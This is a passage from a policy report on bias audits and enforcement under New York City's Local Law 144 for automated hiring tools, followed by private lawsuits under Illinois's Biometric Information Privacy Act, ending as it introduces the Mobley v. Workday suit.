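The published audits show many of the same problems. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues looked for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. The team, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job position as one audit. They copied the figures into a single dataset and checked each entry against the original.

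In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. This finding is compatible with the much lower rate in the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which found nine low ratios among 386, or about one in 43. The audits in that study contained about 30 ratios each. If low ratios fall at random at that rate, about half of audits that size will include at least one.

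Some low ratios probably reflect small groups and chance, so the 53 percent is not the share of tools that discriminate. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a nonwhite group's rate was below four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed less of a pattern in which groups had higher or lower rates.

Fifty-four percent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest selection rate. This mistake can hide a low ratio. If three groups have selection rates of 60, 50 and 42 percent, the lowest ratio should be 0.70, but dividing by 50 instead of 60 raises it to 0.84.

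Missing demographic information was more common still. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these people far outnumbered those with complete records. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and *x* more people of unknown identity might all belong to it, then:

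s ÷ (n + x) ≤ the group's true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose the tool selected 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women. The women's selection rate is 45 percent and the men's is 50 percent, a ratio of 0.90. The sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 are women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate falls to 36 percent and the ratio to 0.72. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.12.

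Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios in audits that reported enough information could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28 percent if the missing applicants were instead assumed to have the same mix of groups as the known ones. A reported ratio of 0.9 can therefore be weak reassurance, although neither figure estimates how many tools are biased. Auditors could easily narrow the range by publishing the selection rate of people whose race or sex is unknown, which the city does not require.

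Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16 percent used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. In at least one audit, the test data were fake scores from a random number generator. In another, every group had the same selection rate. Such audits probably reveal little about a tool's effect on real applicants.

Some employers posted identical figures. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same underlying analyses, though the researchers could not establish why. The audits may have pooled data from several employers, which is lawful. It was often impossible to tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

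Despite these gaps, some companies described their results as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

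### What the ratio leaves out

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an audit "shall include but not be limited to" testing for disparate impact on the groups in federal employment reports, so the statute did not confine audits to race and sex. The department's rule made those calculations the minimum and added nothing about age, disability, pregnancy or religion. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the required groups.

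Age could easily be added to the existing calculation, but disability would be harder to add because US law generally bars employers from asking about it before a job offer, and different disabilities affect test performance in different ways. To find out whether a video interview penalizes people with a speech impairment, for example, someone would have to examine the interview software rather than count its results.

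Audits also do not test validity, which is whether a tool measures something the job requires. Burrows describes this as the test that civil rights law applies to any screening device. Before the rule was final, a commenter in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that an audit based solely on impact ratios equates bias with differences between groups. A tool that ranked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1.00 in a large sample but be useless. A fair test of a skill the job requires could have a ratio below 0.80 because the groups had different training. Without evidence of validity, a reader cannot tell whether a gap is unjustified or whether a tool with no gap is useful.

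Each audit also covers a single tool, while an applicant may have to get past several. If a group has a ratio of 0.85 at each of two successive stages, its overall ratio is about 0.72, which is below the four-fifths line even though the ratio in each audit is above it.

Newer hiring software may be even harder to assess this way. An AI agent, a system that carries out several steps on its own, can request more documents before it decides. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for such agents, measures whether they request extra evidence more often for candidates from some groups than others, which current audits do not examine. It also gives an agent pairs of applications that differ only in the name, so any change in the decision must be caused by the name. An impact ratio cannot establish this because real groups of applicants differ in many ways.

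### The case for a simple measure

The audit's narrow scope has advantages. An auditor needs only counts of people and results, not the vendor's code. The formula is the same for every tool, and employment lawyers already know it from the federal guidelines. A validity study would cost more and leave more room for experts to disagree. Several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought a mandatory, standard measure was important, though they wanted it to suit the tool's purpose. One saw the law as a flawed first attempt that would make later ones better.

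The published audits support only part of this defense. The calculation takes little work, but getting the data can take a long negotiation with a vendor. The figures are mostly not comparable, even though they share a formula, because one report uses an employer's own records, another uses pooled records and a third uses invented ones. In 62 percent of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job for which the employer used the tool, and in 86 percent they could not find the date of first use, which the city requires. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the successors appeared to reuse data from the same period, so even following one employer over time was difficult.

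The fixed formula made errors easier to find. Outsiders could recognize a ratio above 1 as a departure from the rule, and they could test the effect of missing data because many reports gave the number of applicants whose demographic category was unknown. They could have checked much less if each company had chosen its own measure of fairness.

Most of these faults are in the data rather than the formula, so the city could correct them and keep the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard, machine-readable format, a clear account of how the auditor combined the data, and measures that reflect the cutoff scores employers actually use. The city could also require an employer with enough applicants to publish its own results next to any pooled ones. In the first pooling example, employer A would have to show the 0.60 as well as the 0.83. Smaller employers could keep using pooled data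 if they reported how much of it was their own.

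## How New York City looks for violations

Gerchick and colleagues found errors in the bias audits by reading documents that anyone can download. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could do the same, and it has legal powers that researchers lack. Instead it has mostly waited for complaints, and it received two about hiring software in the first two years of enforcement.

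### From a complaint to a fine

An applicant who suspects a violation can complain online or call 311, the city's general information and complaint line, which should pass the complaint to the department. Staff can then check the employer's website for an audit and a notice, ask for records, or have the employer demonstrate its software. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. If the department finds a violation, it can settle with the employer or seek a fine.

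The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so the total can grow quickly, but only if the department establishes how long the employer used the tool unlawfully and charges for each day.

The department has rarely opened a case without a complaint. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told a City Council committee that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had provided no new resources to fill that gap. She said the department had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach", which had so far included roundtables with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups, and a guide to common questions.

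### Twelve test calls

The New York State Comptroller, whose staff audit state and local agencies, published a review of this system on December 2, 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, the first two years of enforcement. The auditors interviewed city officials, read the department's policies and called 311 to see what happened to a complaint. They judged the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

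Only three of 12 test calls reached the department, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. DLA Piper gives the same proportion. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that operators often sent callers to other agencies, and that one told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. How to file a complaint online was also unclear, because the instructions did not mention such complaints.

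Lost calls probably explain only a small part of the shortage of complaints. If three-quarters of real complaints were also lost, the two recorded complaints would imply about eight attempts in two years, in a city of more than eight million people. Twelve calls are too few for a precise estimate, but even a much higher loss rate would imply few attempts. Most people who might have had grounds for a complaint seem never to have tried to file one.

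### One problem or seventeen

The department did review some employers on its own, examining 32 companies that had published bias audits and identifying one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. One company could have several of these problems, so 17 is not a count of companies. Each problem remains only a potential violation unless the department investigates it.

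Even so, the gap is large. According to DLA Piper, the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it. It also did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had helped it write the rules for the law. The comptroller's staff were not specialists in hiring software either, so a lack of expertise explains the gap only partly, at best.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, the firm responsible for most of the audits with impossible ratios. DCI sells bias audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement, but its account of the comptroller's findings agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures.

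The choice of companies was a more basic problem than the quality of the review. All 32 came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with posted audits, so reviewing them could reveal a bad audit but not a missing one. The review left out employers that had posted nothing, and null compliance hides any violators among them.

The comptroller's staff suggested ways to find possible violations. They searched discrimination cases brought by the EEOC and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, for companies that made or used hiring tools. If a federal case accuses a company of screening applicants with software, that company is an obvious one to ask about its bias audit. The department did not routinely follow such leads.

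The city also did not routinely track the dates of posted audits. The employers behind the 12 reports from 2023 for which Gerchick and colleagues found no later report would have been good candidates for a first round of letters, even though some may have stopped using the tool.

### What a rejected applicant can see

Complaints work well when the victim knows what happened. A worker denied pay for a sick day knows that it happened, who did it and roughly how much money is owed. The same department received 291 complaints under the city's sick-leave law in the year to June 2020 and 178 in the following year, according to the New York City Comptroller, whose office is separate from the state comptroller's.

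An applicant rejected by software usually gets the same short email as one rejected by a recruiter. To complain under Local Law 144, she has to suspect that the employer used software and know that the city regulates it. Then she has to look for an audit and, if she finds none, decide that this breaks the law, without knowing how much weight the employer gives the software's score.

The candidate notice should at least tell the applicant that the employer uses such a tool. But an employer that illegally omits the notice also deprives the applicant of the best evidence of the violation. The most thorough violators are therefore the least likely to attract complaints, while an employer that gives notice but posts a flawed audit is easier to catch.

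An applicant also has little to gain from reporting a violation. In the same two years, the department's sick-leave cases won 4,854 employees about $2.7 million in restitution, roughly six times what employers paid in fines. Under Local Law 144, the city keeps the fine, and the applicant gets neither the job nor any money. Applicants who think the tool discriminated against them have a stronger reason to bring a discrimination claim elsewhere than to report a missing document.

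This comparison is limited because the hiring law would produce fewer complaints than the sick leave law even if violations were equally visible. Most workers in the city have a right to sick leave, while nobody knows how many employers use a covered hiring tool. Still, the department can enforce the law in hiring when job seekers know what was done to them. In early 2026, the department (DCWP) announced the result of a lawsuit over illegal advance fees, which customers of CMP Employment Agency knew they had paid. The agency had to pay $2,266,500 in civil penalties and more than $979,600 in restitution.

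### The department's reply

According to Timko and Schmidt, the department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The claim about noncompliance is weak because the department had looked for violations mostly where it was unlikely to find them. Its explanation about resources is more persuasive, since the City Council had given a technical and unfamiliar law to an agency that also licenses more than 45,000 businesses.

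The city agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, proper records and more help from the technology office. It also agreed to monitor the yearly audit requirement and to use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations.

The department declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violations without them. It also would not fully investigate the potential violations that the comptroller's staff had found, though it said it might review some. The accepted changes should therefore improve how the department handles complaints, but it still depends on applicants to notice most violations. The main exception is monitoring yearly audits, which will help mostly with employers that have already posted an audit.

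### A new commissioner

A more aggressive commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over in January 2026, within weeks of the comptroller's report. He had led consumer protection at the FTC and joined the administration of the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Its first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026).

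Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the City Council in March that the department had carried out more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations the previous year. They had secured $47.5 million for New Yorkers, most of it from a single settlement with Starbucks over work schedules. In May, Levine returned with a list of new cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchises, employment agencies, a storage company and a used-car dealer. On neither occasion did he mention Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, though the department may have sent letters or settled cases under the law without announcing them.

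Lack of staff is becoming a weaker excuse. The department had 409 employees in May and was authorized to have 561, the most in its history. It will add 77 positions in the budget year that began in July, but Levine said these would go first to major new laws. The department also reports its results in dollars returned to workers, which gives it a reason to put cases that recover wages ahead of missing bias audits.

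Levine also doubts that disclosure does much to protect people from algorithms. In a speech about personalized prices and wages, *DCWP Commissioner Levine Delivers Remarks at the California Law Review* (2026), he argued for clear limits on what companies may do. His main example was the city's minimum pay rate for delivery workers, now more than $22 an hour. An official can check it by comparing hours with pay, without knowing how an app's algorithm assigns trips. Local Law 144 sets no comparable limit, so even perfect enforcement would only lead companies to publish more audits.

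The department's attention may be shifting. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's November alert describes a new Research and Analytics Division that can support complex, data-driven investigations, and it advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. This is advice about a risk, not evidence that the department has brought a case, but such alerts can persuade cautious employers to comply.

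New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. A separate bill would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with its own complaint portal, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Council Member Julie Won introduced the bill in May, and it had seven sponsors that month. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose fines. A better portal would fix the routing problem, and the outreach the bill requires might make more applicants aware of the law, but neither would show applicants which employers use a covered tool.

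### When a violation pays

Economists have a simple way to ask whether a fine will change behavior. An employer that considers only money complies when:

cost of compliance < chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose a bias audit costs $20,000 a year, though the actual price depends on the tool and on the state of the employer's records. If the city fined an employer for every day of a year, the fines would total $546,500, with $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364. (Wright and colleagues calculated a maximum $1,000 higher because they also counted the first day at $1,500.) The audit costs 3.7 percent of that total, so complying is cheaper if the employer thinks its chance of being caught and fined in full is higher than 3.7 percent.

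A single $500 fine never deters this employer. Even if the department caught it every year without fail, it would save $19,500 a year by paying the fine and skipping the audit. The number of days the department charges for therefore matters enormously:

| Days of unlawful use charged | Total fine | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | None is high enough |
| 30 | $44,000 | 45% |
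| 90 | $134,000 | 15% |
| 365 | $546,500 | 3.7% |

Fourteen days of fines total $20,000, so a shorter period would not deter the employer even if it were certain to be caught. If the department responds first with education, the employer can wait for a letter before buying the audit, and its expected penalty is close to zero regardless of the fines the statute allows.

An employer's chance of being caught is unknown, but it depends on whether the department looks at the employer and then recognizes the violation. In its review of the 32 companies, the department found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17. If all 17 were real, the department recognized about 6 percent of them. At that rate, it would catch about 3 percent of violators a year if it looked at half of them. That is too few to deter an employer from skipping a $20,000 audit, even if getting caught meant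 a full year of fines. Through June 2025 the department probably looked at far fewer than half, because its leads were two complaints and a list of companies that had already posted audits.

In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught. In practice, the city has much more room to improve detection than to raise fines. If an employer has one chance in a thousand of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to deter it. Few tribunals would impose that for a missing document, and only the unlucky employers who were caught would pay it while everyone else ignored the law. If the chance of being caught rose to 4 percent, the existing maximum fine would be enough, as long as the department was willing to charge for the whole year.

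One official could do a first search of every employer in the study by Wright and colleagues in about 196 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, at the half hour per employer that the study allowed its students. It would be harder to ask the employers that had posted nothing whether they use a covered tool, and to check the answers of those that say no. The department could do this for a random sample each year. Every employer would then face some chance of being checked, even if none of its applicants complained, and the city would get its first sound estimate of how many employers the law covers.

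### What the formula leaves out

Some employers comply even when a fine is very unlikely. Eighteen employers had posted audits by November 2023, within months of the law taking effect, when the department had hardly begun to enforce it. Their lawyers may have insisted, or they may have wanted to look fair to applicants. Clear instructions may matter more than fines to companies like these, which is the best argument for the department's emphasis on education.

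Instead of buying an audit or risking a fine, some employers can more cheaply reduce the weight of the software score until the law no longer applies. Stricter enforcement would push more employers to do this, and the department would need to interview recruiters or examine records to find out which of them had claimed to make the change without doing so.

The penalties are also less certain than the table suggests. Under the statute, each failure to notify a candidate is a separate violation, so an employer with thousands of applicants could owe much more than $546,500. But the city doesn't always collect the penalties it wins. In a case reported by City Limits, officials doubted they would collect any money because the company was no longer operating. This is less of a concern with the large employers that are most likely to use hiring software.

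The cost of compliance varies even more, because it includes the consequences of publishing the audit. Suppose an employer expects low impact ratios and thinks that posting them would add a 5 percent chance of a $365,000 discrimination settlement, the amount in the case that Wright and colleagues cited. That adds $18,250 to the expected cost of complying, so deterring the employer from violating the law would take a 7 percent chance of being caught, up from 3.7 percent. With a larger settlement, the chance would have to be higher still. The employers with the worst results therefore need the closest scrutiny, but a review limited to published audits cannot find those that keep their results private.

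## Private lawsuits under Illinois's biometric privacy law

People affected by a BIPA violation can sue, so enforcement does not depend on an agency noticing the violation. Settlements with five companies (Facebook, Google, TikTok, BNSF Railway and Snap) total more than $950 million. Some claims were large enough to bankrupt ordinary businesses, and in 2024 the legislature reduced what plaintiffs can recover.

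### Consent before the first scan

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the hand or face. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long. It must also get a written release, which can be signed electronically. An employer may make signing a condition of the job, so the law does not guarantee workers a real choice.

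The company must also publish a policy for destroying the data within three years of its last contact with the person. It may not sell the data and generally needs consent to share it. The law exempts government agencies and their contractors, many financial institutions, and data that health care providers collect from patients.

The legislature wrote in the statute that it singled out biometric data because a person can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a fingerprint.

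The court can award a winning plaintiff statutory damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus her lawyers' fees, and can order the company to change its practices. The evidence is usually simple, since an employer either has a worker's signed release or does not.

### How the claims grew

Hardly anyone sued under BIPA in its first seven years. The early cases, which began in 2015, were mostly against technology companies that recognized faces in photographs. Lawyers then began suing employers that used fingerprint time clocks, and the Illinois Supreme Court had to decide what the statute meant.

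The first major ruling was *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). The theme park company had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass in 2014, and his mother sued because nobody had obtained written consent. She did not claim that anyone had stolen or misused the print. The statute lets any person "aggrieved" by a violation sue, and Six Flags argued that this required some further harm. The Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously that the violation of the boy's legal rights was enough. Most later class actions depend on this ruling, since workers rarely know what happened to their fingerprints after an employer's time clock recorded them.

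BIPA sets no deadline for suing. An appeals court had allowed five years for some violations but only one year, the limit for claims such as libel, for selling or disclosing data. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, decided in February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court allowed five years for all of them. The longer deadline matters most at companies with high turnover, where the people employed at some point in the past five years can far outnumber the current staff.

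Two weeks later the court decided *Cothron v. White Castle*. Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain and scanned her finger to see her pay stubs and use a company computer. White Castle argued that it could have broken the law only with her first scan after BIPA took effect in 2008, so her suit came too late. The court held, by four votes to three, that a claim arises with every scan and every transmission of the data. The ruling let Cothron's suit proceed but multiplied what White Castle might owe. Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) reports the company's estimate that a class of up to 9,500 workers could claim more than $17 billion, which is about $1.8 million per worker.

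The majority agreed with a federal court that companies would have "little incentive to course correct" if only the first scan counted (quoted in McDermott Will & Emery, *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*). A company that had missed its chance to get consent could then keep scanning without adding to its liability. The majority also said that damages were discretionary, so a judge could award less than the full amount, and it invited the legislature to clarify the law. When the court refused to rehear the case, three justices dissented, writing that the ruling "threatens the survival of businesses in Illinois" (quoted in Mondaq, *Illinois Supreme Court Declines to Reconsider Privacy Act Per Scan Damages*).

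White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker before legal fees. The company had estimated that it could owe about 1,800 times the settlement amount.

### A verdict and several settlements

The first BIPA case to reach a jury also ended in a settlement well below the original figure. BNSF Railway had truck drivers scan their fingerprints at the gates of its Illinois rail yards. Richard Rogers, one of the drivers, sued for all of them. BNSF blamed the contractor that ran the gates, but in October 2022 the jury found that the railroad had recklessly or intentionally broken the law 45,600 times, once for each driver. The judge then did the multiplication:

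45,600 violations × $5,000 = $228,000,000

In 2023 the same judge threw out the damages because *Cothron* had described them as discretionary, and he ordered a new trial on the amount. BNSF settled before that trial for $75 million, a third of the original award, or about $1,645 per driver before legal fees. The verdict had counted each driver only once, so even without the multiplication *Cothron* allowed, the sum was large because the class had so many members.

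Facebook paid the most, $650 million, to settle a suit over a feature that suggested names for the faces in users' photographs. The class included about 6.9 million people in Illinois, so at $1,000 each, Facebook could have owed $6.9 billion. The parties agreed on $650 million after the judge objected that Facebook's earlier offer of $550 million was too little, and the court approved the settlement in 2021. It came to $94 for each class member, but fewer than a quarter filed claims, so each claimant was due at least $345 after the lawyers received $97.5 million.

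A settlement with Clearview AI shows how a class can settle with a company that has little money. Clearview collects photographs from public websites to build a search engine for faces. Suits from several states went before one federal judge in Chicago. Under the settlement, the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview if the company was sold or listed on the stock market. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue over a set period. At the company's January 2024 valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth about $51.75 million.

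The class covered everyone in the United States whose biometric data was in Clearview's database. If only ten million people had split that sum equally, each would have received about $5 before legal fees. Instead, each Illinois resident would get ten shares, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. The allocation reflects differences in the law, because BIPA offered the strongest claims and most Americans had no biometric statute to rely on.

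On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, canceled the approval of the settlement. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, wrote that nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people due a single share. He also noted that the lead lawyers replaced all eight original class representatives after they refused to agree to the deal. The objectors had complained that victims would profit from the growth of the business they were suing. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that brought the appeal, had argued that class members were effectively being asked to endorse that business. Hamilton did not consider the equity stake unfair in itself, because the alternative might have been bankruptcy. The case went back to the trial court more than six years after the first suits, with no money paid to the class.

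A separate BIPA suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already achieved more in practice. Its 2022 settlement barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out. According to Hamilton, Clearview's only customers since then have been government agencies and their contractors. A fine or damages award alone would not have guaranteed this change in the company's conduct.

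### One recovery per person

Plaintiffs filed more than 2,000 BIPA cases in the roughly six years before February 2023, or about 330 a year, according to figures in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2025). Filings in Illinois state courts rose 65 percent in the two months after *Cothron*. The brief also counts 349 state cases in the year before the legislature amended the law. The yearly average includes federal cases and the later count does not, so comparing them cannot establish whether the surge lasted.

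The amendment took effect on August 2, 2024, about 18 months after *Cothron*. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits only one violation, and that person can recover at most once. A similar rule covers repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The legislature also confirmed that electronic signatures are valid, which makes compliance easier.

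The business group's brief illustrates the difference with a company whose 100 workers each clock in and out once a day, five days a week, for 48 weeks. Each worker scans a finger 480 times a year. If the time clock also sends each scan to another company without consent, that adds 480 disclosures per worker.

| How the court counts violations | Damages if negligent | Damages if intentional or reckless |
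|---|---|---|
| Every scan and every disclosure | $96 million | $480 million |
| One recovery per worker for collection and one for disclosure | $200,000 | $1 million |
| One recovery per worker in total | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Even the defendants' side disagrees about which of the lower rows is right. The Chamber of Commerce uses the middle one. *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, a client alert by Maatman, Ryan and Zmick from a law firm that defends companies, describes the maximum as $5,000 per person. The law's text seems to favor the middle row, because it limits collection and disclosure in separate paragraphs.

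The legislature did not say whether the limit applied to cases already in court, and federal judges in Chicago soon disagreed on the question. One applied it to an older case, partly because the limit was consistent with the original text. Another refused in *Schwartz v. Supply Network*, finding that "public statements by a handful of individual lawmakers" could not make the amendment a mere clarification, according to McGuireWoods (2024).

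The Seventh Circuit decided the question for federal courts on April 1, 2026, holding in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the amendment applies to pending cases. Reginald Clay said he had scanned his finger about 1,500 times to enter the railroad's facilities. At $5,000 per scan, he alone could have claimed $7.5 million. When the Illinois legislature doesn't specify whether a change covers earlier conduct, courts apply a procedural change to pending cases but a substantive change only to later conduct. The court treated the amendment as procedural because it changed the section on remedies and left the consent requirements alone.

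Clay and the other plaintiffs answered that *Cothron* had made each scan a separate violation, so the amendment took away rights they already had. The Seventh Circuit read *Cothron* narrowly, as deciding when a claim arises but not how to count violations for damages. Even the Chamber of Commerce, which supported the railroad, had told the court that *Cothron* allowed plaintiffs to recover for each scan.

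The Illinois courts may therefore rule differently, and they have final authority on Illinois law. No Illinois appellate court had ruled on the question when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* was published. The law firm also points out that lower damages can affect which court hears a case. To enter federal court as a large class action, a case generally needs more than $5 million at stake. At $5,000 per person, reaching that threshold takes more than 1,000 people. Many suits against small and medium-sized employers may therefore stay in state courts, which *Clay* does not bind.

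Experts still expected the ruling to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). But when a class is large, the total claim can be enormous even if each person can recover only once. A class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app could cost the company up to $32.5 billion, and in summer 2026 the Seventh Circuit declined to hear Apple's appeal of the class certification, according to *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026). The $32.5 billion would be $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

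Suits against employers and transport companies have continued too. In October, Bilyk (2026) reported in *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit* that a class action against Union Pacific, covering potentially thousands of truck drivers, could go ahead. The amendment made such cases less valuable, but lawyers still have a reason to bring them when the class is large.

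### What companies changed

The best evidence that BIPA changed behavior comes from individual companies. White Castle did not ask Cothron for consent until 2018, about ten years after the law required it. By then, many employees had begun suing over time clocks. The timing suggests that the lawsuits had more effect than the statute alone, although one company's behavior doesn't establish a general pattern.

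Consent forms have also started to appear in the lawsuits. In 2026, a judge certified a class of workers suing the trucking company Universal Intermodal even though some of them might have signed consent forms, according to Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*. A form protects an employer only if the worker signed it before the first scan, so a company that adopts one late can still owe damages for the earlier period.

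Facebook made a larger change in November 2021, nine months after the court approved its settlement, when it announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people worldwide. The company cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the Illinois case was probably one of several causes.

Other companies withheld products or features from Illinois. Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognizes its owners' faces, in the state, and Google turned off the Nest doorbell feature that learns to identify familiar visitors. The law doesn't ban either product, but a doorbell's owner can consent only for herself, and the maker has no practical way to get a signed release from every visitor. Whether this is a success depends on how one weighs the visitors' privacy against the owner's convenience. These cases show that a state law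 can change what a large company offers, as well as its paperwork.

In 2021 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *West Bend Mutual v. Krishna Schaumburg Tan* that an insurer had to defend a tanning salon against a BIPA suit under an ordinary business policy. Many insurers responded by excluding biometric claims from their policies. A business without coverage has more reason to get its forms right, but if it gets them wrong, there may be less money for the people it harmed.

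The compliance rate is unknown because nobody has counted how many Illinois employers use biometric time clocks and how many of those have signed releases. The number of lawsuits is a poor substitute, since filings can rise because more companies are breaking the law or because more lawyers have learned how to sue them.

### Are the violations harmless?

Critics of BIPA mainly object that its penalties are too large for the harm. In many time-clock cases, nobody alleges that the fingerprints were stolen. The workers knew they were scanning their fingers, and many would have signed a consent form if given one. The Chamber of Commerce calls the lack of a form a technical failure, and it warned that counting every scan as a violation could destroy companies whose mistake had not harmed their workers.

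The Illinois Supreme Court had answered part of this in *Rosenbach*. It reasoned that if people could sue only after someone misused their data, the law would do nothing until the damage was irreversible. The court also thought compliance would probably cost little compared with that damage. This reasoning is persuasive for the basic duty to get consent, because a short form costs an employer very little and the law has been public since 2008. It doesn't justify a $96 million award against a company with 100 workers, and the majority in *Cothron* did not try to justify one.

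Small businesses have a stronger complaint. Many have no legal department, and they may install a time clock without realizing that its fingerprint sensor creates legal duties. By the Chamber of Commerce's count, small businesses were the defendants in about 75 of the 349 state cases in the year before the amendment, and in about a third of the 83 federal cases pending in 2025. The defendants included nursing homes, a furniture store, a ping-pong bar and a neighborhood nonprofit. Although the Chamber advocates for business, its figures still suggest that most defendants were larger. But a small firm is less able to survive a judgment, or even the cost of defending itself.

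The threat of a huge award also helped plaintiffs in negotiations. A company facing a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars could not safely rely on a judge's discretion to reduce it, so it might settle a case it had a fair chance of winning. Trade associations whose Illinois members employ more than 2.9 million people were among those who asked the court to reconsider *Cothron*, in a 2023 brief (National Association of Manufacturers, 2023). The amendment removed most of this pressure for employers with small workforces.

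It also brought back the problem that worried the *Cothron* majority. Once an employer has illegally scanned a worker's finger, scanning it again adds nothing to the statutory damages for collection. But each new employee adds another claim, and a court can order the employer to stop. An employer that continues after being sued also risks a finding that it acted recklessly, which raises damages from $1,000 to $5,000 per person. For most employers this should be enough reason to correct a mistake, because doing so costs so little.

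Lawyers' fees are harder to assess. A worker with a $1,000 claim could not pay a lawyer by the hour to sue a railroad, and no lawyer would take the case without the prospect of a fee. But the lawyers who sued Facebook received 15 percent of the settlement, far more than any single user, and critics conclude that the law mainly benefits lawyers. The Clearview settlement is a better example of what can go wrong, since the plaintiffs' lawyers kept negotiating after their original clients had refused the terms. The appeals court stopped that settlement only because two class members objected and then appealed.

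Private suits can also miss serious problems that plaintiffs cannot see. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Plaintiffs can sue more easily over a visible device, such as a fingerprint clock, than over software whose data may never leave the phone.

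### Suing over hiring software

Derek Mobley is trying to use a private lawsuit to challenge software that the people it evaluates cannot see. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through systems from the software company Workday and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday in a California federal court under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. At least one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, which he offered as evidence that no person had read the application.

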